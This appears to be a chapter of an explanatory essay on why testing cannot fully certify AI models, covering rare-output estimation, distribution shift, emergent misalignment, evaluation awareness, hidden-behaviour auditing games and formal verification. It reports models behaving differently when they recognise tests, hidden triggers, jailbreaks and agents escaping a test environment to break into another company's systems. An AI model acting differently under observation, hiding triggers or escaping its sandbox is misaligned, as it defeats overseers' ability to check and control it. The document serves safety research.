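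In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) tried to estimate how often a model's top choice for the next token would be some rare target. They used the model's gradients to search for inputs that make the target more likely. They studied transformers with one, two and four layers and eight kinds of artificial text. To establish the true probabilities, which were between one in a billion and one in 100,000, they ran the model on 2³² (about 4.3 billion) random inputs. Each estimation method could run the model only 2¹⁶ (65,536) times, too few for ordinary sampling to find most of the targets even once.

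They compared importance sampling with a method that does not need to find any failures. It records the internal signals just before the model's last step for a sample of inputs and splits each signal into two uncorrelated parts. It then combines every first part with every second part, so 2¹⁶ real signals would give 2³² artificial ones, and counts how many of these would produce the target. The method is accurate only if the two parts are independent, and uncorrelated parts can still depend on each other. In these experiments, both methods beat ordinary sampling, and importance sampling gave the better estimates.

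Wu and Hilton give an example in which the order should reverse. Suppose a model outputs a cryptographic hash of its input, a scrambled code that nobody can feasibly reverse. No search will find an input that gives a chosen code, so importance sampling will probably return an estimate of zero. Yet the probability of that code is easy to estimate by treating the codes as random. A harmful behaviour triggered by a well-hidden password poses a similar problem for any method that has to find the password first.

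Their experiments concern single tokens and inputs whose tokens are independent, which is far from a conversation in which a model gradually carries out a harmful plan. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) studied a more realistic case by applying importance sampling to harmful answers on StrongREJECT, a set of forbidden requests. For most requests, 1,000 importance samples gave about the same estimate as 10,000 ordinary samples.

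*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) breaks a rare event into a series of less rare steps. A one-in-a-billion event, for instance, can be split into nine one-in-ten steps, and a tester can estimate the probability of each step from a modest sample. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) sample only from the original model but periodically shift their effort to the unfinished answers that seem most likely to turn harmful, based on the model's internal signals. They report more efficient and reliable estimates than ordinary sampling gives on safety-related tasks, including with large current models.

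## When use differs from the test

Every method of estimating failure rates gives an estimate for the distribution the tester drew the inputs from. Once a model is in use, its inputs often come from a different distribution. For example, a bank might test a chatbot on last year's customer questions and then release it in another country. Researchers call this difference a *distribution shift*.

The examiner with the 128-sided die could state with 95 per cent confidence that the network was wrong on at most five inputs. If it is wrong on exactly five and users send it only those five, it fails every time, even though the examiner's statement was true.

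How much a guarantee weakens depends on how much more common the bad inputs become. Let P(x) be the probability of input x in the test and Q(x) its probability in use, and suppose Q(x) is never more than w times P(x). Adding up the probabilities of all the inputs that the model gets wrong gives

expected error in use ≤ w × expected error on the test distribution.

If 10,000 tests produce no failures, the limit on the error rate is 3 in 10,000. If no input is more than ten times as common in use as in the test, the limit in use is 30 in 10,000. In the die example, the probability of each bad input rises from 1/128 to 1/5, so w is 25.6 and the limit is 25.6 × 5/128 = 1.

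If users send inputs that the tester could never have drawn, no finite w satisfies the condition. The average error may still be low if such inputs are rare. If they make up 2 per cent of use and the rest follows the test distribution, they add at most two percentage points to the error. But the test provides no information about how the model behaves on that 2 per cent.

When the inputs in use come from a different distribution than the test inputs, it matters which function training found. Two functions that each have an expected error of at most 1 per cent on the test distribution can disagree on at most 2 per cent of inputs from it, because at least one of them is wrong wherever they disagree. A developer who cares only about average error on that distribution can accept either. But the two may disagree on every input outside that distribution, and the developer cannot tell from the test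 results which one training found.

### Underspecification

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) studies how often this happens in practice. It calls a training procedure *underspecified* if it could return many different models that do about equally well on held-out data from the training distribution.

Underspecification differs from a more familiar problem, in which the wrong behaviour improves a model's score. One network for diagnosing skin lesions relied on the ink that surgeons had drawn around suspicious lesions. The ink helped to predict the diagnosis in the training data, so a model had to use it to get the best possible test score, and retraining on the same data would not have helped. In an underspecified problem, some of the models with top scores would also work well in use, but nothing in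 the training procedure favours them over the others.

The simplest example from D'Amour and colleagues is an epidemic. In a standard model, infected people pass on the disease at a rate β and remain infectious for D days on average. Early in the epidemic, infections grow at the rate β − 1/D, so we can estimate only this difference from early case counts. Suppose the growth rate is 0.2 per day. A rate β of 0.3 with D = 10 days fits, and so does a rate of 0.7 with D = 2 days. About 30 per cent of the population is infected at the peak with the first pair of values, and about 4.5 per cent with the second. When D'Amour and colleagues fitted the model to simulated early data, the forecast depended on the starting value of D in the fitting procedure.

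They then trained neural networks repeatedly on the same data, changing only the *random seed*, a number that fixes the random choices in training, such as the starting weights. They checked that the networks matched on an ordinary held-out test and compared them on *stress tests*, whose inputs were chosen to differ from the training data. For image recognition, they trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard network, on ImageNet. They also fine-tuned 30 copies of a larger network, BiT, from one pretrained version, varying the seed and how they set the new weights' starting values.

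| Test images | ResNet-50: average accuracy (standard deviation) | BiT: average accuracy (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Objects in unusual settings (ObjectNet) | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

Between copies of ResNet-50 trained with different seeds, accuracy varied about twenty times as much on pixelated images as on ordinary ones. A copy's score on ordinary images did not predict its score on the corrupted ones. However, most of the loss was common to all the copies. Pixelation lowered accuracy by about 56 points on average, while changing the seed typically shifted the result by two or three. Retraining with other seeds reveals only part of what the data leave undetermined, so D'Amour and colleagues call their method a conservative indicator.

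The same thing happened with models intended for hospitals. Ten networks that detect eye disease in retinal photographs differed only in the random seed used for fine-tuning. Their scores varied more on photographs from a camera type absent from the training data than on the standard test. Two of them estimated risk almost identically for the four familiar camera types but quite differently for the new one.

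Language models also differed in their use of stereotypes. D'Amour and colleagues pretrained BERT five times and fine-tuned each version 20 times to judge how similar two sentences are. The models' scores on the standard test were all between 0.87 and 0.90. But the correlation between a model's gender associations for occupations and the share of women in those occupations ranged from 0.3 to 0.7.

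### One hundred copies of BERT

McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, found much larger differences. They fine-tuned 100 copies of BERT to decide whether one sentence follows from another. The copies started from the same pretrained weights and differed only in the initial weights of a small final layer and the order of the training examples.

All 100 models scored between 83.6 and 84.8 per cent on the standard test. On average, a pair of models gave the same answer to 93.1 per cent of the questions, although two models that each got 16 per cent wrong could have disagreed on up to 32 per cent.

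McCoy and colleagues then tested for a shortcut. In the training data, a sentence whose words all appear in another sentence usually follows from it. A model that relies on this pattern will wrongly conclude from "the doctor visited the lawyer" that the lawyer visited the doctor. The correct answer to every question below is "does not follow", and guessing would get 50 per cent of them right.

| Why the second sentence does not follow | Lowest accuracy | Highest accuracy | Average |
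|---|---|---|---|
| Subject and object change places | 0% | 66% | 19% |
| The sentence contains a prepositional phrase | 4% | 76% | 41% |
| The sentence contains a relative clause | 9% | 67% | 33% |
| The sentence joins two nouns with "and" | 12% | 72% | 45% |
| The first sentence is passive | 0% | 4% | 1% |

The averages below 50 per cent show that the copies tended to share the shortcut, but its strength varied widely in four of the five categories. Every copy failed on passive sentences, so there was almost no variation there. Agreement between training runs therefore does not show that the copies have learned the right function.

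McCoy and colleagues suggest that training favored many solutions equally, which left the outcome to chance. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes later work that supports this, in which the copies that handled such sentences fairly well and those that failed lay in separate regions of low loss.

Some variation between runs is only sampling noise. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) reports fine-tuning two sizes of BERT 1,000 times each on another language task. The smaller model's error rate had a standard deviation of 0.80 percentage points on the test set, but an estimated 0.21 points on the whole distribution, so most of the apparent difference between seeds came from the particular questions in the test. For the larger model the figures were 2.24 and 2.08 points, so nearly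 all of the variation was real. Sampling noise also cannot explain the standard deviation of 17 points for swapped subjects and objects, because even a test with only 100 questions would produce at most five points by chance.

These experiments support a premise of Santos-Grueiro's theorem, that two models can agree throughout the tests and differ elsewhere. Ordinary training unintentionally produced models that came close to this. But the researchers found the differences by testing the models on other inputs, which the theorem rules out.

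### Language models trained from different seeds

More recent work repeats the comparison with models that generate text. The largest models are too expensive to train many times, so most of the evidence comes from smaller ones. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) compared 50 training runs of Pythia models, ten at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Each run's seed determined its starting weights and how its training text was divided into batches.

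For models of a given size, accuracy on multiple-choice tests was generally consistent across seeds. Only two of the 50 runs stood out, and both had shown sudden jumps in loss during training. Agreement on individual answers was weaker. Van der Wal and colleagues measured it with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, and found values of about 0.5. If a question has four options and models choose each equally often, a kappa of 0.5 means that two models give the same answer 62.5 per cent of the time.

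In *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025) used the same family of models and measured how far apart two models' next-token probabilities were. Early in training, the models become more alike as they learn how common each word is. They then diverge as they begin to use context, even though they are all getting better at prediction. Later they slowly become more alike again, though this happens faster in larger models and never really happens in the smallest ones.

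The models agreed most on common words and on function words such as "the" and "of". On rare words, they disagreed more after training than before it, when all of them gave nearly uniform predictions. A test based on average loss gives rare words little weight.

Average loss barely depends on the random seed. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports a standard deviation in loss of about 0.008 between training runs of a 300-million-parameter model. But models with similar loss can have different abilities. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) trained 1.3-billion-parameter models from eight seeds and found that accuracy on many benchmarks varied greatly, while the models' ability to predict Wikipedia text stayed relatively stable. Accuracy still varied substantially when only the starting weights changed and the data order stayed the same.

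In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025), Zhao, Qin and colleagues trained small transformers from hundreds of random seeds to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40 digits. At many model sizes, the models fell into two clusters, those that could do the longer sums and those that mostly could not. The share in the successful cluster rose gradually with model size, but a single training run at each size could make the ability seem to appear suddenly. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) links sudden jumps in ability in Pythia models to the moment when a model learns to attend to the parts of the input that a task requires.

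Zhao and colleagues found the same split in a pretrained language model, Qwen2.5. They reset its last layers to random values and continued training it, 80 times for each mixture of news text and multiple-choice questions. With 10 per cent questions, some copies of the half-billion-parameter version learned to answer in the required format, while others never did. All 80 copies of the 1.5-billion-parameter version learned it. Greater size can therefore remove this random variation between copies on a given task, although it might return on a harder one.

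Fine-tuning also adds variation. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) fine-tuned a 35-billion-parameter model three times, changing only the seed. Accuracy varied more between these three runs than it did with any change to the data or the training recipe. The training fixed some behaviours, since all three models reasoned entirely in Greek and at similar length, but it left others open. The share of answers without the requested final line ranged from 3 to 41 per cent.

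Safety behaviour varies too. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), a study of 150 fine-tuned checkpoints, reports different harmfulness scores for models whose training differed only in the seed. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) finds that which prompts get round a model's refusals depends much more on its individual pretraining run than on its training data.

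A test of one trained model does not automatically apply to a second model trained by the same recipe with a different random seed. The test remains valid for the first model as long as the inputs come from the tested distribution, because the seed does not affect that model's function after training.

### Emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning can also change a model's behaviour on subjects that the new examples never mention. In 2025, Betley and colleagues reported that fine-tuning a language model on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, could make it misbehave on unrelated tasks, an effect known as *emergent misalignment*.

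*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) describes a similar experiment with Llama-3.3-70B, an open model with 70 billion parameters. After the model was fine-tuned on risky financial data, its rate of misaligned answers rose from 0 to 40.7 per cent, and its score on MASK, a test of honesty, fell from 56.3 to 46.2 per cent. A held-out test of more financial examples would not have revealed the change in its behaviour outside finance.

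The financial examples did not require this result, because a function that gave risky financial answers and treated every other subject as before would also have fitted them. If training produced a random function from those that fit, behaviour on other subjects could have changed in any direction.

The evidence suggests that narrow fine-tuning changes behaviour on other subjects in a fairly regular way. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tried to steer fine-tuning towards other solutions by changing the learning schedule. They did not find a strong run that was better aligned on other subjects and had a similar or lower training loss. They could also predict how well aligned the model's answers to particular evaluation questions would be after fine-tuning from its internal signals for those questions before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning shifted the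 internal signals for training prompts and unrelated prompts in similar directions.

The Llama experiment is another sign of regularity. The researchers took a direction in the original model's internal signals that corresponds to honesty, and pushed the misaligned model's signals along it. Depending on the method, the MASK score rose to 79.4 or 74.6 per cent, and the rate of misaligned answers fell to 24.2 or 20.8 per cent. So the direction still largely corresponded to honesty after fine-tuning, although pushing along it only partly corrected the misalignment.

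A preference for short descriptions could explain why the change spreads, because "give harmful advice" is a shorter rule than "give harmful advice about money and good advice about everything else". But nobody has measured the lengths of such rules in a real model, and the change spreads unevenly, with some questions getting far worse answers than others.

Emergent misalignment is evidence that behaviour outside the training data is not arbitrary. It also shows that this behaviour can have a regular bias that developers don't expect. Developers can learn about such a bias by testing fine-tuned models on many subjects, and use what they learn when they train the next model.

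### Users who choose the inputs

A user who wants a harmful answer can create a distribution shift deliberately, by searching for inputs on which the model fails. *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, by Wolf, Wies and colleagues (2024), contains a theorem about such users. It treats a language model as a mixture of two components, one ill-behaved and one well-behaved:

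P = αP₋ + (1−α)P₊.

Here α is the weight of the ill-behaved component P₋ before the user has written anything. A prompt changes the weights according to Bayes' rule, so text that P₋ is more likely to produce raises the weight of P₋.

Suppose α, the ill-behaved component's starting weight, is one in a million, and a user writes sentences that are each ten times as likely under that component as under the other. After six sentences the two components have about equal weight. After nine, the ill-behaved one has 99.9 per cent of the weight. If a developer makes α a thousand times smaller, the user needs only three more sentences to reach the same point.

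The theorem generalises this. If the ill-behaved component misbehaves after every prompt, and its text remains distinguishable from the other component's, then some prompt will make the whole model behave almost as badly as the ill-behaved component. This holds for any α above zero, and the prompt length needed grows only with the logarithm of 1/α. In experiments with a chat version of Llama 2, a few sentences expressing an unwanted attitude changed the model's answers. Wolf and colleagues used a fine-tuned model in place of the ill-behaved component, because there is no natural way to extract one from a real model.

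The main objection is that a real model may not be a mixture of this kind. For example, a model might ignore its prompt and have a one-in-a-million chance of producing something harmful in each sentence. Harmful sentences would always be possible and easy to recognise, but no prompt could make them more likely. The theorem does not apply to this model because it has no component that misbehaves consistently. Nor does it apply to a model that disregards suspicious parts of a prompt, or one that returns to good behaviour after a harmful passage.

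The argument therefore depends mostly on the assumption that the ill-behaved component stays bad after every prompt. Wolf and colleagues leave to future research how well actual models fit the mixture. If a model does resemble such a mixture, a very low failure rate on ordinary inputs offers little protection against a determined user.

### Evaluation awareness

Sometimes the test itself causes the shift, because details such as an invented company or an unusually convenient opportunity to cheat can distinguish it from ordinary use. If a model's behaviour depends on such details, which Santos-Grueiro calls evaluation awareness, good test results may not carry over to ordinary use. Other researchers use the term for the mere ability to tell tests from use, which a model can have without behaving differently.

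*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute, uses two measures of whether a model recognizes a test. For prompted awareness, researchers ask a model whether a given transcript comes from a test. For unprompted awareness, they count how often a model mentions being tested in its reasoning or answers without being asked.

*EvalDetectBench* (2026) cites an earlier study of prompted awareness that used 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources and nine leading models. The study scored the models by AUROC, the probability that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random transcript from ordinary use. On this scale, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation, the best results were 0.83 overall and 0.95 for transcripts in which a model carries out a task with tools.

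An AUROC of 0.95 implies that some cut-off on the model's ratings flags at least 68 percentage points more of the test transcripts than of the ordinary ones. A model whose behaviour depended on those ratings could therefore behave very differently in tests and in ordinary use.

Other researchers look for the distinction inside the model by training a *linear probe*, a simple classifier that reads a weighted sum of the model's internal signals. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports probes that separated test prompts from ordinary ones in all six open models studied, with an AUROC above 0.7. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025), which covers 15 models from 0.27 billion to 70 billion parameters, finds that the separation grows with model size according to a power law. These results show that the information is present in the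 model, but they don't show that it affects what the model does.

Models have also mentioned tests without being asked. *EvalDetectBench* traces the first such observation to a 2024 report by Anthropic on its model Claude 3 Opus. During a task, the model suggested that part of its prompt might be a joke or a test of whether it was paying attention. Developers have since documented evaluation awareness in the system cards, or safety reports, of several leading models.

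How much a model's ability to recognise tests distorts the results depends on how its behaviour changes and how often it recognises them. Suppose a model misbehaves in 5 per cent of cases when it does not recognise a test, and never when it does. If it recognises 20 per cent of the tests, the measured failure rate is 4 per cent, close to the true rate. If it recognises 95 per cent of them, the measured rate is 0.25 per cent, a twentieth of the true rate. Counting the cases where a model writes that it is being tested may miss most of the cases where it recognises a test, because a model can respond to a sign of testing without mentioning it.

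Evaluators try to reduce the problem by making tests more like ordinary use. The AI Security Institute collected records of models doing ordinary work to compare with its tests. The comparison helps to separate signs of a test in the environment, such as an implausible file system, from signs in the task itself. Evaluators can fix an unrealistic environment. But a high-stakes task, such as one that would let a model sabotage its developer's research, may still signal a test however realistic the environment is, because models rarely receive such tasks at present.

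Suspicion caused by the task need not invalidate the test. If the same tasks later occur in use, they should cause the same suspicion, and the test remains a reasonable guide. But this holds only if the test tasks have the same distribution as those in use, which is hard to ensure for situations that have not yet arisen.

*Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) reports that probes could readily identify current tests of deception as artificial. Researchers who find the internal signal that marks a test can also try to suppress it and see whether the model's behaviour gets worse. If it does, the original test results were too favourable, but if it doesn't, the model may still be responding to some other sign that the probe missed. The altered model also computes a different function from the one the developer will release, so the results carry over only if the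 change affected nothing else that matters.

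## What an auditor gains from knowing more than the outputs

A network's parameters fix its output on every input, so an auditor who has them has information about untried inputs that a tester who sees only outputs lacks. For the seven-bit network, the auditor can run all 128 inputs. A language model has too many possible prompts to run, so the auditor has to work out what follows from the parameters, which can be very hard even though they contain all the information needed. Similarly, the rules of chess determine whether White can force a win, but nobody has worked out the answer.

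### A company that changes its model after the audit

Outside auditors often don't have a model's parameters and can only send inputs and record the answers. *Active Fairness Auditing* (Yan and Zhang, 2022) considers a regulator who wants to know whether a lender's model treats two groups alike. The regulator measures the *demographic parity gap*, the share of applicants the model approves in one group minus the share it approves in the other. If the model stays the same, a random sample gives a good estimate of this gap.

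But the company may replace the model after the audit. The regulator can repeat the recorded questions, so the new model must answer them the same way. Yan and Zhang therefore assume the company can switch to any function in the consistent set. They call an audit manipulation-proof if its estimate stays accurate for every function in that set.

Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues (2024), in *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?*, prove what happens if the class contains every function on a finite set of inputs. After the audit, the company can choose a model with any gap within a range of width

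2 − (share of group A audited + share of group B audited).

Suppose each group has 1,000 applicants and the original model approves half of each. The auditor picks 100 people from each group at random and records 50 approvals and 50 rejections in each. The company can then approve the other 900 people in group A and reject the other 900 in group B. Group A would have 950 approvals and group B would have 50, a gap of 90 percentage points. The company could also do the reverse, so the gap can range from −90 to +90 points, a width of 180 points.

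A cleverer auditor might record 100 people in group A whom the model rejected and 100 in group B whom it approved. The largest possible gap in favour of group A is then 80 points and the largest in favour of group B is 100, so the range is still 180 points wide. Choosing the questions differently shifts the range but doesn't narrow it, because the answer about one applicant gives no information about any other. So no strategy for choosing questions can leave a narrower range than randomly sampling the same number of people from each group. To reduce the width to 10 points, the auditor would have to query the model on 95 per cent of each group.

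Verma, Manisha and Gujar (2026), in *Fairness Auditing*, calculate how much a company can always widen a gap in one direction, even when the auditor makes the best choice of B questions. The gap can grow by at least (N − B)/s, where N is the number of people whose decisions would widen the gap if the company reversed them, and s is the size of the larger group. In the example, N is 1,000 and B is 200, which gives the same 80 points. In their tests with logistic regression and small data sets, and again with neural networks, the company could widen the gap by less than the formula gives, because the formula assumes a company that can produce any function and theirs could not.

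### How capacity affects the audit

Godinot and colleagues tested how much room real models leave, using 500 configurations of linear models, perceptrons (simple neural networks), decision trees and boosted trees on three data sets. They measured each configuration's capacity by how well it could fit random labels, as in Rademacher complexity. They then audited a random tenth of the data and measured the range of gaps that remained.

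The range grew with capacity. It reached almost the full 200 points on two data sets, but the effect was weaker on the third, which concerns reoffending. On the two larger data sets, the configurations that predicted best had fairly low capacity. The researchers describe the models an honest company would choose as straightforward to audit. But a company that wanted to evade an audit could usually pick the configuration that was hardest to audit and lose less than 1 per cent in accuracy.

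Godinot and colleagues also extend their theorem to classes that can fit any audit set and remain accurate elsewhere. This version is much weaker because it gives only a minimum width, which is zero or less if the auditor samples the same share of both groups. The experiments are better evidence than this theorem that high capacity makes evasion easier.

A company can also cheat during the audit by giving false answers. Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues (2026), in *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers*, calculate that in an audit of 400 people, split evenly between two groups, changing two answers is enough to hide one percentage point of disparity. They propose that the company label a much larger set of cases. The auditor then retrieves some of the answers by a cryptographic method that prevents the company from knowing which ones were chosen. To hide the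 same disparity, the company has to falsify many more answers and is more likely to be caught. This protects against some manipulation without giving the auditor access to the parameters.

### Whether the theorem applies to language models

The first theorem assumes that the class contains every function on the inputs. This is false for a language model when the inputs are all possible prompts. The model with 8 billion parameters has far too few possible parameter settings to produce every pattern of answers, so its answers to some prompts must limit what its answers to others can be.

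An auditor would struggle to use this. Yan and Zhang describe an audit that needs the fewest questions in the worst case when the auditor doesn't choose them randomly. But they prove, under a standard assumption in computer science, that even estimating that number closely is intractable. The result rules out any method whose running time is a fixed power of the number of functions and the number of inputs. Even such a method would be impractical for a language model, because both numbers are far too large.

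The assumption may also hold well enough on the inputs a regulator cares about. Suppose a lender's model will handle a million applications. A list of yes or no answers takes a million bits, while the parameters of the 8-billion-parameter model take 128 billion. Networks have memorised most of the random labels on more than a million images, so it is plausible that a large model could come close to producing any such list, though the difference in size does not prove that it could produce every one. If so, a company could keep the recorded answers and change most of the rest.

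All of this concerns a company that deliberately swaps its model. An auditor who has a copy of the parameters and can check that the company still runs the same file can rule out a swap without asking further questions.

### Access, data and computing power

Companies are reluctant to give auditors access to their models, partly to protect trade secrets. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) reports that three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices conducting the only outside investigation. They could examine only seven questions agreed beforehand and could not query the main model involved.

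Goyal and colleagues tested how much access helps an auditor compared with more data or computing power. They simulated each auditor with a *probe*, a small neural network they trained on examples with known answers. At the lowest level of access, the probe received only the audited model's final output. Higher levels added the model's scores or word probabilities, then its hidden layers one at a time, starting nearest the output. They measured data by the number of questions or transcripts, and computing power by the number of parameters in the probe.

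| Audit task | Models audited | Data | What helped most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate the demographic parity gap | 1,650 small classifiers | 4 to 100 questions per estimate | Data and computing power |
| Detect an answer that the model gave to a different input | 1,500 small classifiers | 1 to 1,400 questions per model | Access |
| Detect lies by a language model | Four open models with 24 to 72 billion parameters | 100 to 3,000 transcripts per model | Access to one hidden layer |

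For the parity gap, more data reduced the average error by 4 to 10 percentage points when the probe was fairly large. Access beyond the outputs reduced it by only 1 to 3 points. This makes sense because the gap is a difference between two averages of outputs, so the outputs already contain everything the auditor needs to calculate it.

In the second task, a dishonest developer answers a question with the model's response to some other input. Probes that received only yes or no answers did no better than chance, however much data they had. Adding the model's scores raised the AUROC (0.5 for guessing, 1 for perfect separation) by an average of 0.08, and adding the last hidden layer raised it by another 0.06. The middle layer added almost nothing, but the first hidden layer added 0.05, probably because it retains more information about the real input.

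The lie detectors' average AUROC rose by about 0.13 with access to the hidden layer nearest the output, and by at most 0.01 with each further layer. More training data partly made up for lack of access. Without hidden layers, probes trained on 3,000 transcripts reached 0.90, while probes with one hidden layer reached 0.92 with 100 transcripts. Probes with both the layer and the 3,000 transcripts reached 0.98.

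These detectors were trained on one kind of lie, in which the model was instructed to deceive the user about a true or false statement. Goyal and colleagues then tested them on other kinds, such as falsely denying knowledge of the answer to a question from a user with harmful intentions. With full access and the most data, the average AUROC fell from 0.99 to 0.67. On one kind of lie, two of the detectors did no better than chance. Extra training data often made the results on new kinds of lies slightly worse. As with outputs, a detector that uses internal signals can work on one distribution and fail on another.

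### Searching for hidden behaviours

In the lie-detection experiments, the auditor knew what to look for. In an *auditing game*, researchers train a model to have a hidden behaviour, and the auditors have to discover what it is. Goyal and colleagues cite a 2025 game in which a team with access to a model's weights and training data uncovered its hidden objective, while a team that could only send it prompts did not. Because the successful team had both the weights and the training data, this result alone cannot show how much the weights contributed.

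*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) ran a larger comparison, using 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or a secret loyalty to a country. The researchers taught the behaviour through either example conversations or documents that described it, then used one of two methods to train the model not to confess. The auditor was another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, which could chat with each model and then make ten guesses at its hidden behaviour.

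With chat alone, the auditor found the behaviour in 35.5 per cent of attempts. The most useful extra tool raised this to 58.0 per cent without access to the model's internals. It used a second language model to write many varied text openings, which the audited model continued outside the usual chat format. Tools that used internal signals raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent for models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confession, but made almost no difference for models that had learned from conversations. One tool, which pushed the internal signals in a direction associated with honesty, lowered the overall success rate to 22.3 per cent.

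Sheshadri and colleagues found that a tool could surface useful evidence without helping the auditor. The auditor sometimes underused the tool, could not tell the evidence from noise, or failed to draw the right conclusion. Haiku 4.5 is one of Anthropic's smaller models, and a more capable auditor might make better use of the same information. Hidden behaviours that researchers implant may also differ from ones that arise by accident. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) points out that results vary considerably with how researchers trained the model, and it is unclear whether they carry over to naturally occurring behaviours.

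### Proofs that cover every input

An auditor with the parameters can also try to prove that a network has some property on every input in a stated set. This is called formal verification, and engineers use it to check division circuits. In general, though, such proofs are extremely hard to compute for networks.

A neural network can contain logical operations. If x and y are each 0 or 1, then ReLU(x + y − 1) is 1 only when both are 1, and 1 − ReLU(1 − x − y) is 1 when at least one of them is. The expression 1 − x swaps 0 and 1. Someone can combine these operations into a network that outputs 1 exactly when its inputs satisfy a chosen logical formula. A proof that this network never outputs 1 is also a proof that nothing satisfies the formula, and nobody knows a method that finds such proofs quickly for all formulas.

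Counting cases also shows the difficulty. Once we know which ReLU units return zero, the network is a linear formula. But 300 units have 2³⁰⁰, or about 2×10⁹⁰, possible combinations. The task becomes much easier if the inputs vary only slightly, because most units then behave the same way throughout. For example, a tool might prove that no small change in brightness alters the label of one photograph, but that proof would not cover other photographs.

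Researchers compare neural network verification tools in an annual competition. Eight teams took part in 2025, with 16 regular benchmarks and nine extended ones (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). These benchmarks have exact specifications, but nobody has written one for honesty.

Understanding how a network works can shorten a proof about its performance. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) studied small transformers that return the largest of K numbers. If K is 10 and each number lies between 0 and 63, there are about 10¹⁸ possible inputs, too many to try in a reasonable time. But if a researcher discovers that the network gives more weight to larger numbers and copies the one with the most weight, they can build a proof by checking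 how strongly each number outweighs the others, without running every combination.

*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes the general method, in which a program takes the network's weights and a proposed explanation of how they work, and calculates an accuracy the network is certain to reach. A poor explanation weakens the guarantee but does not make it false. Gross and colleagues tried 102 ways of proving such guarantees on networks from 151 random seeds. More faithful explanations gave tighter guarantees, and shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding of the network.

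The main obstacle they found was that small errors with no apparent structure add up. Suppose the right answer leads its rivals by 10 units, and the parts of the network that nobody understands contribute 10,000 terms, each either +0.01 or −0.01. If the signs are effectively random, the terms usually add up to about 1 in either direction, and the network gives the right answer. But a proof that cannot rule out an unlucky combination has to allow for a total of −100, so the guarantee might be worthless even if the network is almost perfectly accurate. A current language model has vastly more parts than these small transformers, and researchers understand a far smaller share of them.

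Like other bounds on average error, even a good guarantee of this kind can leave room for a hidden trigger.

### Is evidence from inside a network just as finite?

Arvan's third step treats evidence about a model's inner workings as just as limited as evidence from its answers. This is true of much current research. Researchers have to run the model on particular prompts to record its internal signals, and conclusions from one set of prompts can fail badly on another, as they did with the lie detectors.

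The weights can support conclusions about every input, because the network uses the same weights for all of them. Suppose an auditor opens the seven-bit network and finds that all 40 weights leading from the third input to the first layer are zero. The third bit then cannot affect the output, whatever the other six are. The auditor has read 40 numbers and run no tests, but the number of functions the network might compute has fallen from 2¹²⁸ to 2⁶⁴. This also excludes any "grue"-type rule in which the third bit matters only on untested inputs.

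Evidence about mechanism can also reveal a trigger that nobody could find by testing. A model might contain a circuit that multiplies two numbers in the prompt and misbehaves if the product equals a stored 600-digit number. Random prompts would practically never set it off, and finding the two factors might be beyond any existing computer. But an auditor who recognised the circuit would know that the model had a trigger, and a developer could remove it without knowing the factors.

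So the fourth step of Arvan's argument, that bad rules fit the evidence as well as good ones, does not hold for evidence of this kind. Two models that compute different functions must differ somewhere in their parameters, even if they agree on every test. In the earlier example of Bayes' rule, a model that passed every test still had a 17 per cent probability of lying after it gained power. Suppose the developer also has an inspection method that detects 60 per cent of hidden rules like this one and raises a false alarm for 5 per cent of truthful models. If the method finds nothing, the probability that the model has such a rule falls from 17 to about 8 per cent.

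*White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* (2026) reports a method that changes a language model's internal signals for a concept and measures the effect on its predictions. The method often found substantial bias where an ordinary test of inputs and outputs found little. A test with a different set of altered inputs then confirmed the bias. In this small-scale case, the internal evidence correctly indicated how the model would behave on inputs that the first test did not include.

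The inspection figures of 60 and 5 per cent are invented, and nobody has established comparable figures for hidden goals in large models. Researchers could estimate them from models with implanted behaviours, but would have to assume that behaviours that arise naturally look similar inside. It is also harder to show that a mechanism is absent than to show that one is present. An auditor who finds the circuit that makes a model answer truthfully would still have to account for the rest of the network to show that no other circuit can override it. Real weights are seldom exactly zero, so the auditor would have to limit the combined effect of billions of small contributions, which is already difficult in proofs about small transformers.
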